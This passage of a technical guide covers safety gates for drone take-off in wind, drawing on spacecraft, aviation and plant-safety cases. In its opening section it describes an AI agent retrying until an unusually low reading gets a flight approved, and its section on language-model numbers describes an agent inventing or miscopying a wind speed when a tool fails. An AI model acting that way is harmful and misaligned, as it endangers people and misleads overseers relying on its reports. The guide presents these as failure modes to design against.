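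Hysteresis matters more with an AI agent, because an agent can repeat its request every few seconds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of an unsafe approval, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one. Real errors are not fully independent, since a wrong conversion factor affects every reading, but an agent that keeps asking will still tend to be approved on an unusually low reading. Requiring several low readings in a row makes this less likely.

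That requirement is a minimum duration. Engineers can also require one before a stop, so that a brief gust does not shut the system down, but the system then keeps running in dangerous wind during the wait. One solution is to stop sooner in stronger wind. HOMER Energy, which makes software for modelling power systems, cites a Vestas turbine that stops after one second above 32 m/s, one minute above 24 m/s or ten minutes above 20 m/s. Take-off requests are simpler because waiting on the ground is safe, so the gate can refuse after one high reading and approve only after several low ones.

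### Wind settings on real drones

Drone makers and software companies offer several of these settings, but their defaults vary. The PX4 autopilot's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes one wind threshold that triggers a warning and another that triggers an action. The action can be to hold position, return, land or cut the motors. The default is to do nothing, so an operator who sets only the threshold gets no protection from it.

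PX4 uses minimum durations elsewhere. If two satellite receivers disagree about the drone's position in flight, the autopilot reacts only after the disagreement has lasted two seconds. For most faults, the drone first holds its position for a set time so that the pilot can intervene. PX4 also has an extreme form of hysteresis for the battery. Once the drone has turned back because it might not have enough charge to get home, it keeps returning even if the estimate improves.

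Other products differ in how much they leave to the operator. DeltaQuad's *High Wind Failsafe Trigger* describes a drone that returns by default when it detects wind above 14 m/s, though the user can switch this off. FlytBase's software for docked drones lets the operator choose both the threshold and the action, according to its manual page *Failsafes*.

Some published figures are limits rather than trip values. DJI (2026) recommends a setting that blocks flights when the forecast wind exceeds the aircraft's rating. If the setting compares the forecast with the rating itself, there is no guard band for forecast errors, and the CHIRP accident happened with a forecast below the limit. Skydio's *Operating in Winter Conditions* gives a limit of 28 mph, including gusts, for its X10 drone, and Skydio (2026) gives 27 mph for launches from a dock. The 1 mph (0.45 m/s) difference is less than the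 0.58 m/s standard uncertainty in the running example, so it cannot serve as a guard band for a mast 50 m below the drone.

### Who may raise a trip value

The operator of a US nuclear plant can't simply raise a setpoint that causes too many shutdowns, because the setpoint limits are part of the plant's licence and changing them takes a licence amendment. The NRC allows one alternative. It approves the calculation method and a control programme in advance, and the plant can then revise setpoints within that programme. By contrast, on many drones anyone with access to the settings page can change the threshold in seconds.

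Frequent false refusals always create pressure to raise the trip value. Everyone notices a refusal on a day that proves calm enough, because the crew has to wait and the customer complains. An unsafe approval usually goes unnoticed, because most flights in slightly excessive wind end normally, and each of those flights then looks like proof that the old trip value was too strict.

Crews who complain that a refusal was unnecessary are also usually right, because a flight at a reading of 5.9 m/s has about a 91% chance of being safe. Suppose the operator responds by raising the trip value three times over a year, by 0.2 m/s each time. Each step seems small, but the risk at the trip value climbs from 4% to 8%, then 15%, then 25%.

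A safer way to reduce false refusals is to reduce the uncertainty. At the cost rule's risk of 0.1%, halving the conversion uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s, for example by measuring the wind closer to the flight path, would raise the trip value from 4.9 to 5.5 m/s. Halving the anemometer's uncertainty instead would raise it only to 5.1 m/s, because the conversion is the larger source of error.

Sometimes the wind at a site is too close to the limit. Arnholt requires a gap between the setpoint and the normal operating range so that ordinary fluctuations don't keep shutting the plant down. If the average wind at the mast is 5 m/s on most days, a trip value of 4.9 m/s will ground the drone most of the time, so the operator needs an aircraft with a higher wind rating.

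Whoever approves a new trip value should therefore see the calculation behind it, and should not be the person whose schedule suffers from the refusals. The record of each change should include the old and new values, the reason, and the evidence that the errors have become smaller or that the costs have changed. A month of flights without a crash does not count as evidence, because at these risk levels that is likely with either trip value.

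## How readings go wrong before the gate sees them

A trip value of 4.9 m/s is 1.8 m/s below the limit at the mast, which leaves enough room for the ordinary errors of a working anemometer, but faults can cause much larger errors. A wind reading may pass through a data logger, a radio link, a database and a language model before it reaches the gate, and a fault at any stage can change it to another number that looks just as normal.

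The table below gives invented examples of wind speeds for the drone, in m/s. The gate is designed for a ten-minute average from a 10 m mast on open ground, and it blocks the flight at 4.9 m/s or above. The flight is unsafe when the true average is over 6.7 m/s.

| Fault | True average | Value the gate compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice slows the anemometer | 8.0 | 3.0 | Unsafe approval |
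| The output sticks at an old low value | 8.0 | 3.5 | Unsafe approval |
| The output sticks at an old high value | 3.0 | 7.0 | False refusal |
| A worn bearing makes the anemometer read 30% low | 6.9 | 4.8 | Unsafe approval |
| A building shelters the mast | 7.5 | 4.5 | Unsafe approval |
| The anemometer is at 30 m instead of 10 m | 4.4 | 5.1 | False refusal |
| The reading comes from a calmer place several kilometres away | 8.0 | 4.0 | Unsafe approval |
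| The link fails while the wind is rising, and the database keeps the last value | 8.0 | 4.0 | Unsafe approval |
| The link fails while the wind is falling | 4.0 | 6.0 | False refusal |
| Software stores a missing value as zero | 8.0 | 0 | Unsafe approval |
| Software treats m/s as knots and converts them | 8.0 | 4.1 | Unsafe approval |
| Software treats knots as m/s | 4.0 | 7.8 | False refusal |
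| A language model copies a forecast for later in the day | 7.2 | 4.1 | Unsafe approval |

Ice, friction and shelter all lower a wind reading, while few common faults raise it. Crews notice false refusals sooner than unsafe approvals, so faults that last for months are also more likely to cause unsafe approvals.

### Faults in the sensor

A cup anemometer measures wind speed by how fast a set of small cups turns. If ice stops the cups, it reads zero, which is also the correct reading on a still day.

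As an anemometer's bearing wears, its cups turn more slowly and it reads low. It would have to read 27% low before wind at the 6.7 m/s limit registered as 4.9 m/s, the trip value. Until then, the guard band covers the error, but as the error grows, it leaves less of the band for others.

Maintenance can introduce a large error all at once. Suppose a technician fits a new anemometer whose cups turn half as fast as the old one's in the same wind, and nobody changes the conversion factor in the data logger. A 9 m/s wind then reads as 4.5 m/s.

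A faulty sensor contributed to the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. The day before, technicians had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the air meets the wing. The new sensor had an undetected bias of 21 degrees, according to Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down when this angle gets too high, relied on that sensor alone.

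AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarises the official findings in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The investigators found that MCAS was vulnerable to false readings because it relied on a single sensor. The aircraft had a second sensor, but the alert meant to tell the pilots when the two disagreed was not working.

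The crash also shows why a false reading is more dangerous when it can start an action. An iced anemometer can let a drone fly only if someone has proposed a flight, whereas MCAS moved the aircraft's controls without a request from anyone.

Software can also make an undamaged sensor give false readings. On December 16, 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones lost propeller power at heights of 66 m and 56 m, four minutes apart, at a test range in Oregon. Faulty readings from the lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, had led the software to register a landing and cut the power. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports this, citing documents from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

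RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* quotes the NTSB's probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB found no rain in the area that day, citing its final report.

It is also disputed whether the lack of a second confirmation contributed to the crashes. Amazon's previous drone had two metal switches underneath that the ground pushed in on landing, and its software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors indicated one. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. The NTSB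 did not mention the switches in its probable cause. But nothing would have pushed them in at 66 m, so the older two-out-of-three rule would have rejected a landing indicated only by the lidar.

A safety gate might not have helped. If a gate allows an agent to stop the motors only on the ground, but takes the drone's height from the same faulty lidar, it will approve the command at 66 m.

### A saturated sensor

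A sensor saturates when the true value is beyond the top of its scale, so it reports its maximum. This rarely matters for a simple threshold. An anemometer with a maximum of 30 m/s will report 30 m/s in a hurricane, and the gate will refuse the flight. But if someone has set a data logger's range too low, with a maximum of 4 m/s for example, the gate will approve flights in any wind.

Saturation is more dangerous when software uses the reading in further calculations, as it did on Schiaparelli, a European test lander that crashed on Mars on October 19, 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the summary of the official inquiry, describes the sequence:

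1. The parachute opened and the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor saturated.
2. While the sensor signalled saturation, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. It was actually swinging back and forth. The estimate of the lander's orientation ended up about 165 degrees wrong, as if the lander were nearly upside down.
3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly, but the software needed the orientation to convert that distance into a height. The result was a height below the ground.
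4. A consistency check found that the radar and the navigation data disagreed. After five seconds, the software used the radar data anyway.
5. Because the calculated height was negative, the software released the parachute and ran the landing thrusters for only three seconds.

The lander was then still about 3.7 km up. It fell freely and hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

In simplified form, the calculation in the third step was

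height = measured distance × cos(tilt)

A measured distance of 4,000 m gives a height of 4,000 m with no tilt, but about −3,860 m with a tilt of 165 degrees. The software did not check for negative heights, which is a basic plausibility test.

The engineers had expected the saturation signal to last 15 milliseconds. It lasted about one second, according to a European Space Agency statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the lander would then probably have landed safely.

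The consistency check detected the problem. The designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar, so they did not let a failed check exclude it. They had also assumed that any disagreement would be caused by the radar, but the radar was right and the orientation was wrong. A gate has the same weakness if it rejects an inconsistent wind reading for five seconds and then accepts it because the flight is urgent.

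### An anemometer in the wrong place

Even a perfect instrument can measure a different wind from the one the aircraft will fly in. A building to the west of the mast shelters it only when the wind blows from the west. If the operator compared the mast with another instrument only on days of east wind, the comparison would find no error, and the gate would approve unsafe flights when the wind blew from the west.

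Height can be a problem even when a person takes the measurement. Suppose the mast fails and the gate escalates the request to someone with a handheld anemometer, who measures 4.8 m/s about 2 m above the ground. By the height formula used for the trip value, that is equivalent to about 6.0 m/s at 10 m. The probability that the wind is over the limit is then about 12%, compared with 0.06% if the mast had measured 4.8 m/s. A handheld reading taken over a few seconds may also catch a lull.

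Weather stations are often further from the drone than the operator would like. For an MK30 drone crash in February 2025, NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the wind from a station one nautical mile (1.85 km) away. This is close enough to describe the general weather in an accident report. But a line of strong gusts moving at 10 m/s takes about three minutes to cover that distance, and if it comes from the drone's side, it reaches the drone before the station.

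### Old and repeated values

If the radio link to the mast fails, the database may keep returning the last reading it received. To detect this, the gate needs the time when the anemometer took each measurement. Some software replaces that time with the time when the value arrived or was requested. A rule that blocks motion when telemetry is out of date, like the one in Ramos Silva and Burke's DroneServer, cannot detect a two-hour-old reading with a new timestamp. A relay that resends its last value every minute has the same effect, and to the gate it looks like a stuck sensor.

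Clock errors can also let old readings pass the wind check's age limit. Suppose the logger's clock runs an hour fast, perhaps because someone set it to summer time. A reading that is 50 minutes old then appears to come from 10 minutes in the future. Its calculated age is −10 minutes, which is below any maximum, so the gate accepts it. The rule should also return UNKNOWN for any reading timestamped more than a few seconds in the future.

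Even a new ten-minute average includes old measurements. If the wind has been rising steadily by 0.3 m/s per minute, the average lags about five minutes behind, so a reading of 4.8 m/s means the wind is already at about 6.3 m/s.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on December 3, 1999, is probably the most expensive example of software acting on an old signal. According to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a report by a review board at JPL, which managed the mission, each of the three landing legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The first contact detected would shut down the engines. Engineers knew that the legs could briefly trigger the sensors as they unfolded, about 1,500 m above the surface.

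The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two consecutive contact signals. It was not supposed to use the sensors until the lander was 40 m above the surface, but it was already recording touchdowns before then:

| Moment | Sensor signal | Recorded touchdown | Engine shutdown enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legs unfold at 1,500 m | Contact, for a few milliseconds | Yes | No |
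| The lander descends | No contact | Yes | No |
| The lander reaches 40 m | No contact | Yes | Yes, so the engines stop |

The software tested the sensors at 40 m by checking whether they were still signalling contact. They passed because the false signal had stopped about a minute earlier, but nothing had cleared the recorded touchdown. The next Mars project fixed the fault with one line of code that resets the record at each reading.

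Requiring two consecutive signals sets a minimum duration, like the rule that keeps a brief gust from stopping a turbine, but this minimum was too short. In tests, the false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings. The board had another lander's legs unfolded twice in Martian conditions, and each time the signal from at least one leg would have shut down the engines early.

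The original system requirements said that the software should not use the sensor data until the lander was near the surface, but they did not explain that the legs could cause false signals. The more detailed software requirements left out the restriction. The programmers therefore had no reason to clear the record, and nobody tested for the problem.

At 40 m, the lander was descending at about 13 m/s. Without engines, it would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s instead of the planned 2.4 m/s. The lander sent no data during its descent, so this explanation is based on the tests and the code. In *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE*, Casani (2000), who chaired the board, called the evidence compelling but said that other causes could not be ruled out.

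The wind gate's restart rule stores a similar record. It allows flights again after three low readings in a row. If those readings come at dawn and the mast then goes offline, the gate has to clear the record. Otherwise, it might approve a flight at noon because the wind was low at dawn.

### Units, averages and blanks

The NTSB report on the February 2025 crash gives the wind speed and gusts as "6 knots / None". A person can read this easily, but a program can misread it in at least two ways.

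The first error is dropping the unit. A program that reads six knots as 6 m/s will refuse a flight it should approve, because six knots is only 3.1 m/s. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the mast reports 8 m/s and the program assumes knots, it converts the value to 4.1 m/s and approves an unsafe flight.

The second error is to store "None" as zero. An empty gust field may mean that the station detected no strong gusts, or that it does not measure them. It never means that the strongest gust was 0 m/s while the average wind speed was 3.1 m/s. A gate that compares only the gust value with its trip value would approve a flight in any wind whenever that field was empty.

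The danger of substituting zero for a missing reading depends on the kind of limit. It leads to unsafe approvals when the value must stay below a maximum, as with wind, but causes false refusals when the value must stay above a minimum, as with battery charge. Some loggers record a missing value as a code such as −999, which has the same effect as zero if the gate treats it as a number.

A zero inside an average is harder to notice. Suppose the logger calculates the ten-minute average from ten one-minute readings. The wind is a steady 7 m/s, but four of the readings get lost and the software stores them as zeros. The average is then

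(6 × 7 + 4 × 0) ÷ 10 = 4.2 m/s

The gate approves the action even though the true average is over the limit. A wind speed of 4.2 m/s looks like an ordinary reading, whereas exactly 0 might make someone suspicious.

A gate designed for gust readings can approve an unsafe flight if the mast sends it averages. The opposite mix-up causes false refusals. A gate designed for averages refuses the flight when it receives a gust reading of 6.5 m/s, even though the average is only about 4.6 m/s with the gust factor of 1.4.

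### Numbers from a language model

A language model can change a number in ways that an instrument or a radio link can't. For example, a weather page might say "14 knots, easing to 8 knots by noon", and an agent might summarise this as "wind around 8 knots and easing", which turns an unsafe 7.2 m/s into an acceptable 4.1 m/s. The agent could also copy the wind speed from last week's inspection report, or make up a value because the anemometer tool returned an error and the request form requires a number.

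A model can also misinterpret a correct message. Ramos Silva and Burke's models interpreted "success" to mean that the drone had arrived. Similarly, if a weather tool returns "status: OK" with its data, a model could report that the wind is OK.

The gate fetches its own readings to avoid these errors, but it has to make sure they come from the anemometer. If an agent writes site conditions into a shared database and the gate reads them from there, the gate is using the agent's number with no sign of where it came from.

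Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what happens when one agent passes false information to others. They used 32 tasks from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants. Each task came with files such as spreadsheets, documents, images or recordings. Some agents extracted information from the files, and others analysed it or wrote the answer.

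The researchers ran each task normally and then again after corrupting the extracted information. They might change the units in a table without changing the label, alter a number in a document, or blur an image. Everything else stayed the same. They recorded which agents and tools the system used in each run, and compared the two records:

difference = edits needed to turn one record into the other ÷ length of the longer record

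A difference of 0 means the system took the same steps in both runs. The median difference between repeated uncorrupted runs was 0, so the system usually took the same steps when the data had not changed.

They compared 614 pairs of runs, using three language models that are now well behind the best:

| | Same answer as the normal run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps nearly unchanged | 4.5% | 15.3% |
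| Steps changed | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In 15.3% of the runs, the answer was silently wrong, meaning it differed from the normal run's answer while the system appeared to be working normally. These were more than a quarter of the runs in which the answer changed. They processed about as much text as the normal runs, so a monitor looking for errors, retries or unusual costs would have missed them.

Obvious damage was sometimes easier to deal with. In one task, the researchers put stray symbols into cells that should have held numbers. The system took nine steps instead of three but reached the same answer. It had less reason to try another approach when units were changed or numbers were slightly wrong. This is a good reason to send a missing wind reading as an explicit "missing" rather than as any number.

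Mazhar and colleagues put an error into every corrupted run, so the 15.3% shows how often errors stayed hidden. It does not estimate how often errors occur or how often a sensor gate would fail. The researchers also warn that the exact rates depend on how the agents are organised.

The tasks also differed from a wind check. An agent working with a document can notice that a number conflicts with the surrounding text and look for another source. A fixed wind rule treats 4.1 m/s and 8.0 m/s the same way, comparing each with the trip value, so it can't detect a wrong number that looks valid. But many wrong numbers do no harm, because the verdict changes only if the error moves the reading across the trip value. If the gate receives 2.5 m/s when the true average is 3.5 m/s, it still correctly approves the flight.

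## Catching bad readings with redundancy and plausibility tests

To detect a false reading that looks like an ordinary wind speed, the gate must check how the reading changes over time or compare it with something else that depends on the wind.

### Tests on a single sensor

U.S. IOOS, the United States' network of ocean-observing programmes, publishes a manual with eleven tests for live wind data, most written so that a programmer can copy them. The version below adapts several of these tests to the wind gate, with illustrative thresholds. It assumes the mast sends the latest one-minute average and the individual one-second samples along with the ten-minute average.

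```
check(r, now):
    if r is absent, or a speed in it is blank,
       not a number or an error code                 -> MISSING
    if now - r.time > 2 minutes                      -> MISSING
    if r.time > now + 5 seconds                      -> SUSPECT
    if r.average < 0 or r.average > 60 m/s           -> SUSPECT
    if r.gust < r.average                            -> SUSPECT
    if |r.minute - previous.minute| > 5 m/s          -> SUSPECT
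    if the samples of the last 10 minutes
       differ by less than 0.2 m/s                   -> SUSPECT
    otherwise                                        -> VALID
```

The wind rule returns UNKNOWN for both SUSPECT and MISSING, so neither can lead to an approval. The gate should not fall back on the last valid reading. A jump of 6 m/s in a minute may be a fault or the start of a storm, and if it is a storm, the last valid reading was taken before the wind rose. U.S. IOOS uses a single flag for both possibilities, "suspect or of high interest".

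| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A dead radio link | A relay that puts a new time on an old value |
| Range | An error code such as −999 | Metres per second converted as if they were knots |
| Gust against average | An empty gust field stored as zero | A worn bearing, which lowers both values |
| Rate of change | Cups that jam suddenly in a strong wind | Cups that ice up over an hour |
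| No variation | A stuck output | Slowed cups, which still speed up and slow down |

The rate test also responds only at the moment of the change. Suppose the cups jam in a steady 8 m/s wind. The one-minute value drops from 8 to 0 and the test flags it, but a minute later the test compares 0 with 0 and passes. The ten-minute average falls by 0.8 m/s a minute and drops below the trip value of 4.9 m/s after four minutes. The variation test needs ten minutes of identical samples, so every test passes for about six minutes. The gate can close this gap by continuing to treat the sensor as suspect until a person or another instrument has confirmed that it works.

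How well the tests work also depends on the kind of value they receive. One of the manual's example settings fails a sensor if its last five readings agree to within 0.5 m/s. Ten-minute averages that update every minute often agree that closely, because each shares nine minutes of data with the one before. The hovering trace that switched a gate on and off had readings between 5.5 and 5.8 m/s, so it would fail the test even though the anemometer was working. U.S. IOOS also recommends a spike test, which compares a reading with the ones before and after it. A gate can't use that test on the newest reading without waiting for the next one.

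Slow drift passes nearly all of these tests. If a bearing makes the anemometer read one percentage point lower each month, the error uses up the guard band in 27 months, and the reading never jumps, freezes or leaves its range in that time. According to U.S. IOOS, no test on live data can detect such a change.

An operator who takes readings from an outside service needs to know which tests the service runs. Synoptic Data, which distributes readings from many weather networks, removes only out-of-range values by default, and its comparison of wind speed with gusts is optional. The State Climate Office of North Carolina's *Quality Control Methods for the North Carolina Environment and Climate Observing Network* (2021) describes four kinds of automatic check, which run twice an hour. A gate that fetches a two-minute-old reading from such a network may get it before any check has run.

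### Voting

With several anemometers, the gate needs a rule for combining their readings. The usual rules are named for the number of sensors that must read high before the gate refuses. Under one-out-of-two voting, the gate refuses if either of two sensors reads high, and under two-out-of-two, it refuses only if both do.

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of reading low when the wind is too strong and a 3% chance of reading high when the wind is safe. If the sensors fail independently, the rates are:

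| Arrangement | Unsafe approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 3% |
| One-out-of-two | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Two-out-of-two | 2% | 0.09% |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.03% | 0.26% |

One-out-of-two approves an unsafe flight only if both sensors read low, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. But it has two chances of a false refusal. Two-out-of-two reverses the trade. Two-out-of-three lowers both rates, because it takes two failures of the same kind to produce a wrong verdict:

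3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%

False refusals matter for safety too. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand note that needless shutdowns of industrial plants make people lose confidence in the safety system, and that restarting a plant carries its own risk.

A three-sensor gate also has to handle a missing or suspect reading. If it counts that sensor as a vote to refuse, a high reading from either of the other two blocks the flight. If it counts the sensor as a vote to approve, both of the others must read high to block it. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes the same two outcomes for a voting circuit with one failed unit. The circuit becomes one-out-of-two or two-out-of-two, depending on how the unit failed.

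Middle-value selection sorts the three readings and uses the one in the middle. For a single threshold, this gives the same verdict as two-out-of-three voting, and it also gives the gate a wind speed for other calculations. Averaging is worse because one anemometer that reads too low can get a flight approved. If the sensors read 3.1, 5.4 and 5.6 m/s, the middle value of 5.4 m/s blocks the flight, but the average of 4.7 m/s allows it.

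The Space Shuttle's designers planned to discard any input that differed too much from the others and use the middle value of the rest. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, almost nothing about this proved simple. The designers usually limited the difference between two sensors to √2 × 3 standard deviations. For anemometers with a standard uncertainty of 0.3 m/s, that is about 1.3 m/s. Two working anemometers would exceed this limit about once in 370 comparisons, but a faulty bearing that makes one of them read 20% low in a 5 m/s wind causes a difference of only 1 m/s, which is below the limit. The readings also have to be taken at the same time. If the wind is rising by 0.3 m/s a minute, two perfect sensors read five minutes apart will differ by 1.5 m/s, enough to exceed the limit.

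The Shuttle's rate gyros, which measure rotation, caused a worse problem. In orbit they normally read close to zero, so a gyro that had failed at zero looked healthy, even with four gyros to compare. When the spacecraft did turn, the system could reject a working gyro because its reading differed from that of a failed one. Frozen anemometers can cause the same problem. On a calm, icy night, two jammed sensors and a working one all read zero. If the wind then rises to 8 m/s, the readings are 0, 0 and 8, so taking the middle value still gives 0.

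### Failures that sensors share

The 0.03% for two-out-of-three voting assumes independent failures, and ice on a mast doesn't choose one anemometer at a time. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all the sensors together. With a 1% failure probability and β = 10%:

shared failures: 10% of 1% = 0.1%

independent failures: 3 × (0.9%)² = 0.024%

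total: about 0.12%

The total is four times the independent figure, and about 80% of it comes from the shared cause. Adding sensors hardly helps, because the total can't fall below 0.1% however many there are. More reliable sensors lower both parts of the total but increase the proportion that comes from the shared cause. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* puts that proportion at about 87% in an example with more reliable sensors.

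The value of β is often a guess. The checklist in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, gives between 1% and 10% for sensors. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, looked for actual shared failures in about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They recommended 15% for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, where the industry's handbook had assumed 6%. In the three-sensor example, that change raises the failure probability from 0.09% to 0.17%. The 15% figure is based on little data, with 32 shared failures among 112, and some installations had no shared failures for some types of equipment.

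Hauge and colleagues distinguish a root cause, such as a calibration error, from a coupling factor that spreads it, such as one technician calibrating every instrument on a tank. Several of their cases had nothing to do with worn parts. On one occasion, three pressure sensors had their measuring ranges set up backwards. On another, nine level sensors failed because their measuring method did not suit the application. Three anemometers on one mast share the following:

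- **Model.** All three have the same bearings and may have the same design fault. U.S. IOOS warns that the reliable agreement between identical anemometers can give operators false confidence.
- **Weather.** Ice can jam cups, and it can also disable ultrasonic anemometers, which have no moving parts.
- **Calibration.** A technician who enters the wrong conversion factor will probably enter it three times.
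- **Software.** One data logger may store all three missing values as zero.
- **Position.** A building that shelters one anemometer shelters them all.

The mast's position also limits how much voting can reduce ordinary errors. Taking the middle of three readings cuts the anemometer's standard uncertainty from 0.3 to about 0.2 m/s, but all three readings need the same conversion from a height of 10 m to 60 m, which has an uncertainty of 0.5 m/s. The combined uncertainty therefore falls only from 0.58 to 0.54 m/s.

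Using different types of instrument on separate masts removes several of these links. But Hauge and colleagues point out that technicians then work on each type less often and get to know it less well.

### Programs that fail together

Software does not wear out as hardware does, so several copies of one program will all make the same mistake. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

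Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

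Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and the shared faults they analysed occurred at both universities, so some parts of a problem seem to be hard for everyone.

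The study covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what the study had done. In the original paper, they say only that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. An operator also cannot easily prove independence in a particular case. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

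Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that the method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Three wind checks written by the same model could easily mishandle empty gust fields in the same way. Separate versions are still useful if the gate refuses the action whenever they disagree. Swedish railways used two programs this way and turned the signals red when the results differed.

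### Checking against a different quantity

The angle at which a hovering drone tilts into the wind gives an estimate of the wind speed that doesn't involve an anemometer. Engineers call this kind of check analytic redundancy. Setting the sideways part of the thrust equal to the drag gives the wind speed:

m × g × tan(tilt) = ½ρv²C_dA

v = √(2 × m × g × tan(tilt) ÷ (ρC_dA))

For a 2 kg drone with an effective area of 0.08 m², a tilt of 10 degrees corresponds to a wind of about 8 m/s, and 20 degrees to about 12 m/s. The estimate depends on correct values for the drone, so if the operator adds a 0.5 kg camera but leaves the mass at 2 kg, the calculated wind is about 11% too low.

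Real systems use a fuller model of the drone's motion. *Wind profiling in the lower atmosphere from wind-induced perturbations to multirotor UAS* (2020) compared five-minute average wind estimates from a hovering drone with readings from other instruments over three flights. The average error was 0.3 m/s against an ultrasonic anemometer and 1.0 m/s against an instrument that measures wind with sound pulses. When the drone is moving, the software must also account for the drone's own speed. *DOB-based Wind Estimation of A UAV Using Its Onboard Sensor* (2024) describes a method for doing this.

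The estimate comes too late for the take-off decision, but it can tell the drone to return, and it can expose a bad mast before the next flight. For this the gate can use a residual test:

residual = mast reading − reading predicted from the drone's tilt

If both are working, the residuals should scatter around zero. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s, and a worn bearing makes the mast read 3.4 m/s in a 4 m/s wind. A limit of three standard deviations, 2.4 m/s, will not catch this 0.6 m/s error on one flight. But over 25 flights, the average residual has a standard deviation of 0.16 m/s, if the scatter is independent from flight to flight. The limit for the average is then 0.48 m/s, which the error exceeds. Averaging residuals in this way is one of the few automatic ways to find slow drift. It works for faults, but an attacker may be able to keep false readings inside the limit.

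Before take-off, a forecast can serve as the prediction, which U.S. IOOS calls a "virtual neighbor". Forecasts are too rough to reveal a 10% error, but a forecast of 8 m/s is a good reason to distrust three anemometers that all read zero. The manual's test for real neighbours flags a sensor when its reading changes sharply and its neighbour's doesn't, so an anemometer that has read 30% low for a year passes. The operator should therefore have the gate compare the levels as well as the changes.

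A large residual shows that something is wrong, but not which side, and Schiaparelli's designers had assumed that it would always be the radar. A third source of information can identify the faulty side. NASA's F-8 research aircraft had some of its flight-control sensors in pairs, and a disagreement within a pair did not show which sensor had failed. *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW* describes a technique that identified the failed sensor from the physical relationships between the aircraft's other measurements. The technique worked in a simulator and on recorded flight data with artificial failures added.

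### Proof tests

Some failures stay hidden until somebody tests the sensor or the gate must rely on its reading. A jammed anemometer does no harm on a calm day, so the fault can go unnoticed for months. A proof test is a scheduled check for such failures.

If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability that the sensor has failed by time t after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that is small. It rises from zero just after a test to λτ just before the next one, where τ is the interval between tests. The average is half the final value:

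average probability of failure on demand = λτ ÷ 2

If a sensor has a failure rate of 2% a year and is tested every year, the chance that it has failed averages 1% between tests, the figure in the voting example. Testing every three months lowers the average to 0.25%. If the sensor goes five years without a test, the average is almost 5%, and the chance that it has failed is nearly 10% by the end.

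Most tests find no failures, which makes it easy to stop doing them. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, at a rate of two failures per million hours, someone testing one device every year would carry out about 56 tests before the first failure.

Testing all three sensors on the same day slightly weakens the vote, because each sensor is most likely to have failed just before its next test, and those times then coincide. For two-out-of-three voting among sensors with an average failure probability of 1% each, the *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a refining-industry magazine, gives a combined failure probability of 0.04% rather than 0.03%. Testing one sensor every four months takes no more work and has a larger benefit, because a test of any one sensor can reveal that ice or a power surge has disabled all three, within four months instead of twelve. The part of the failure probability that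 comes from such shared causes falls from 0.1% to about 0.03%, provided that a technician who finds one failure checks the other two sensors immediately.

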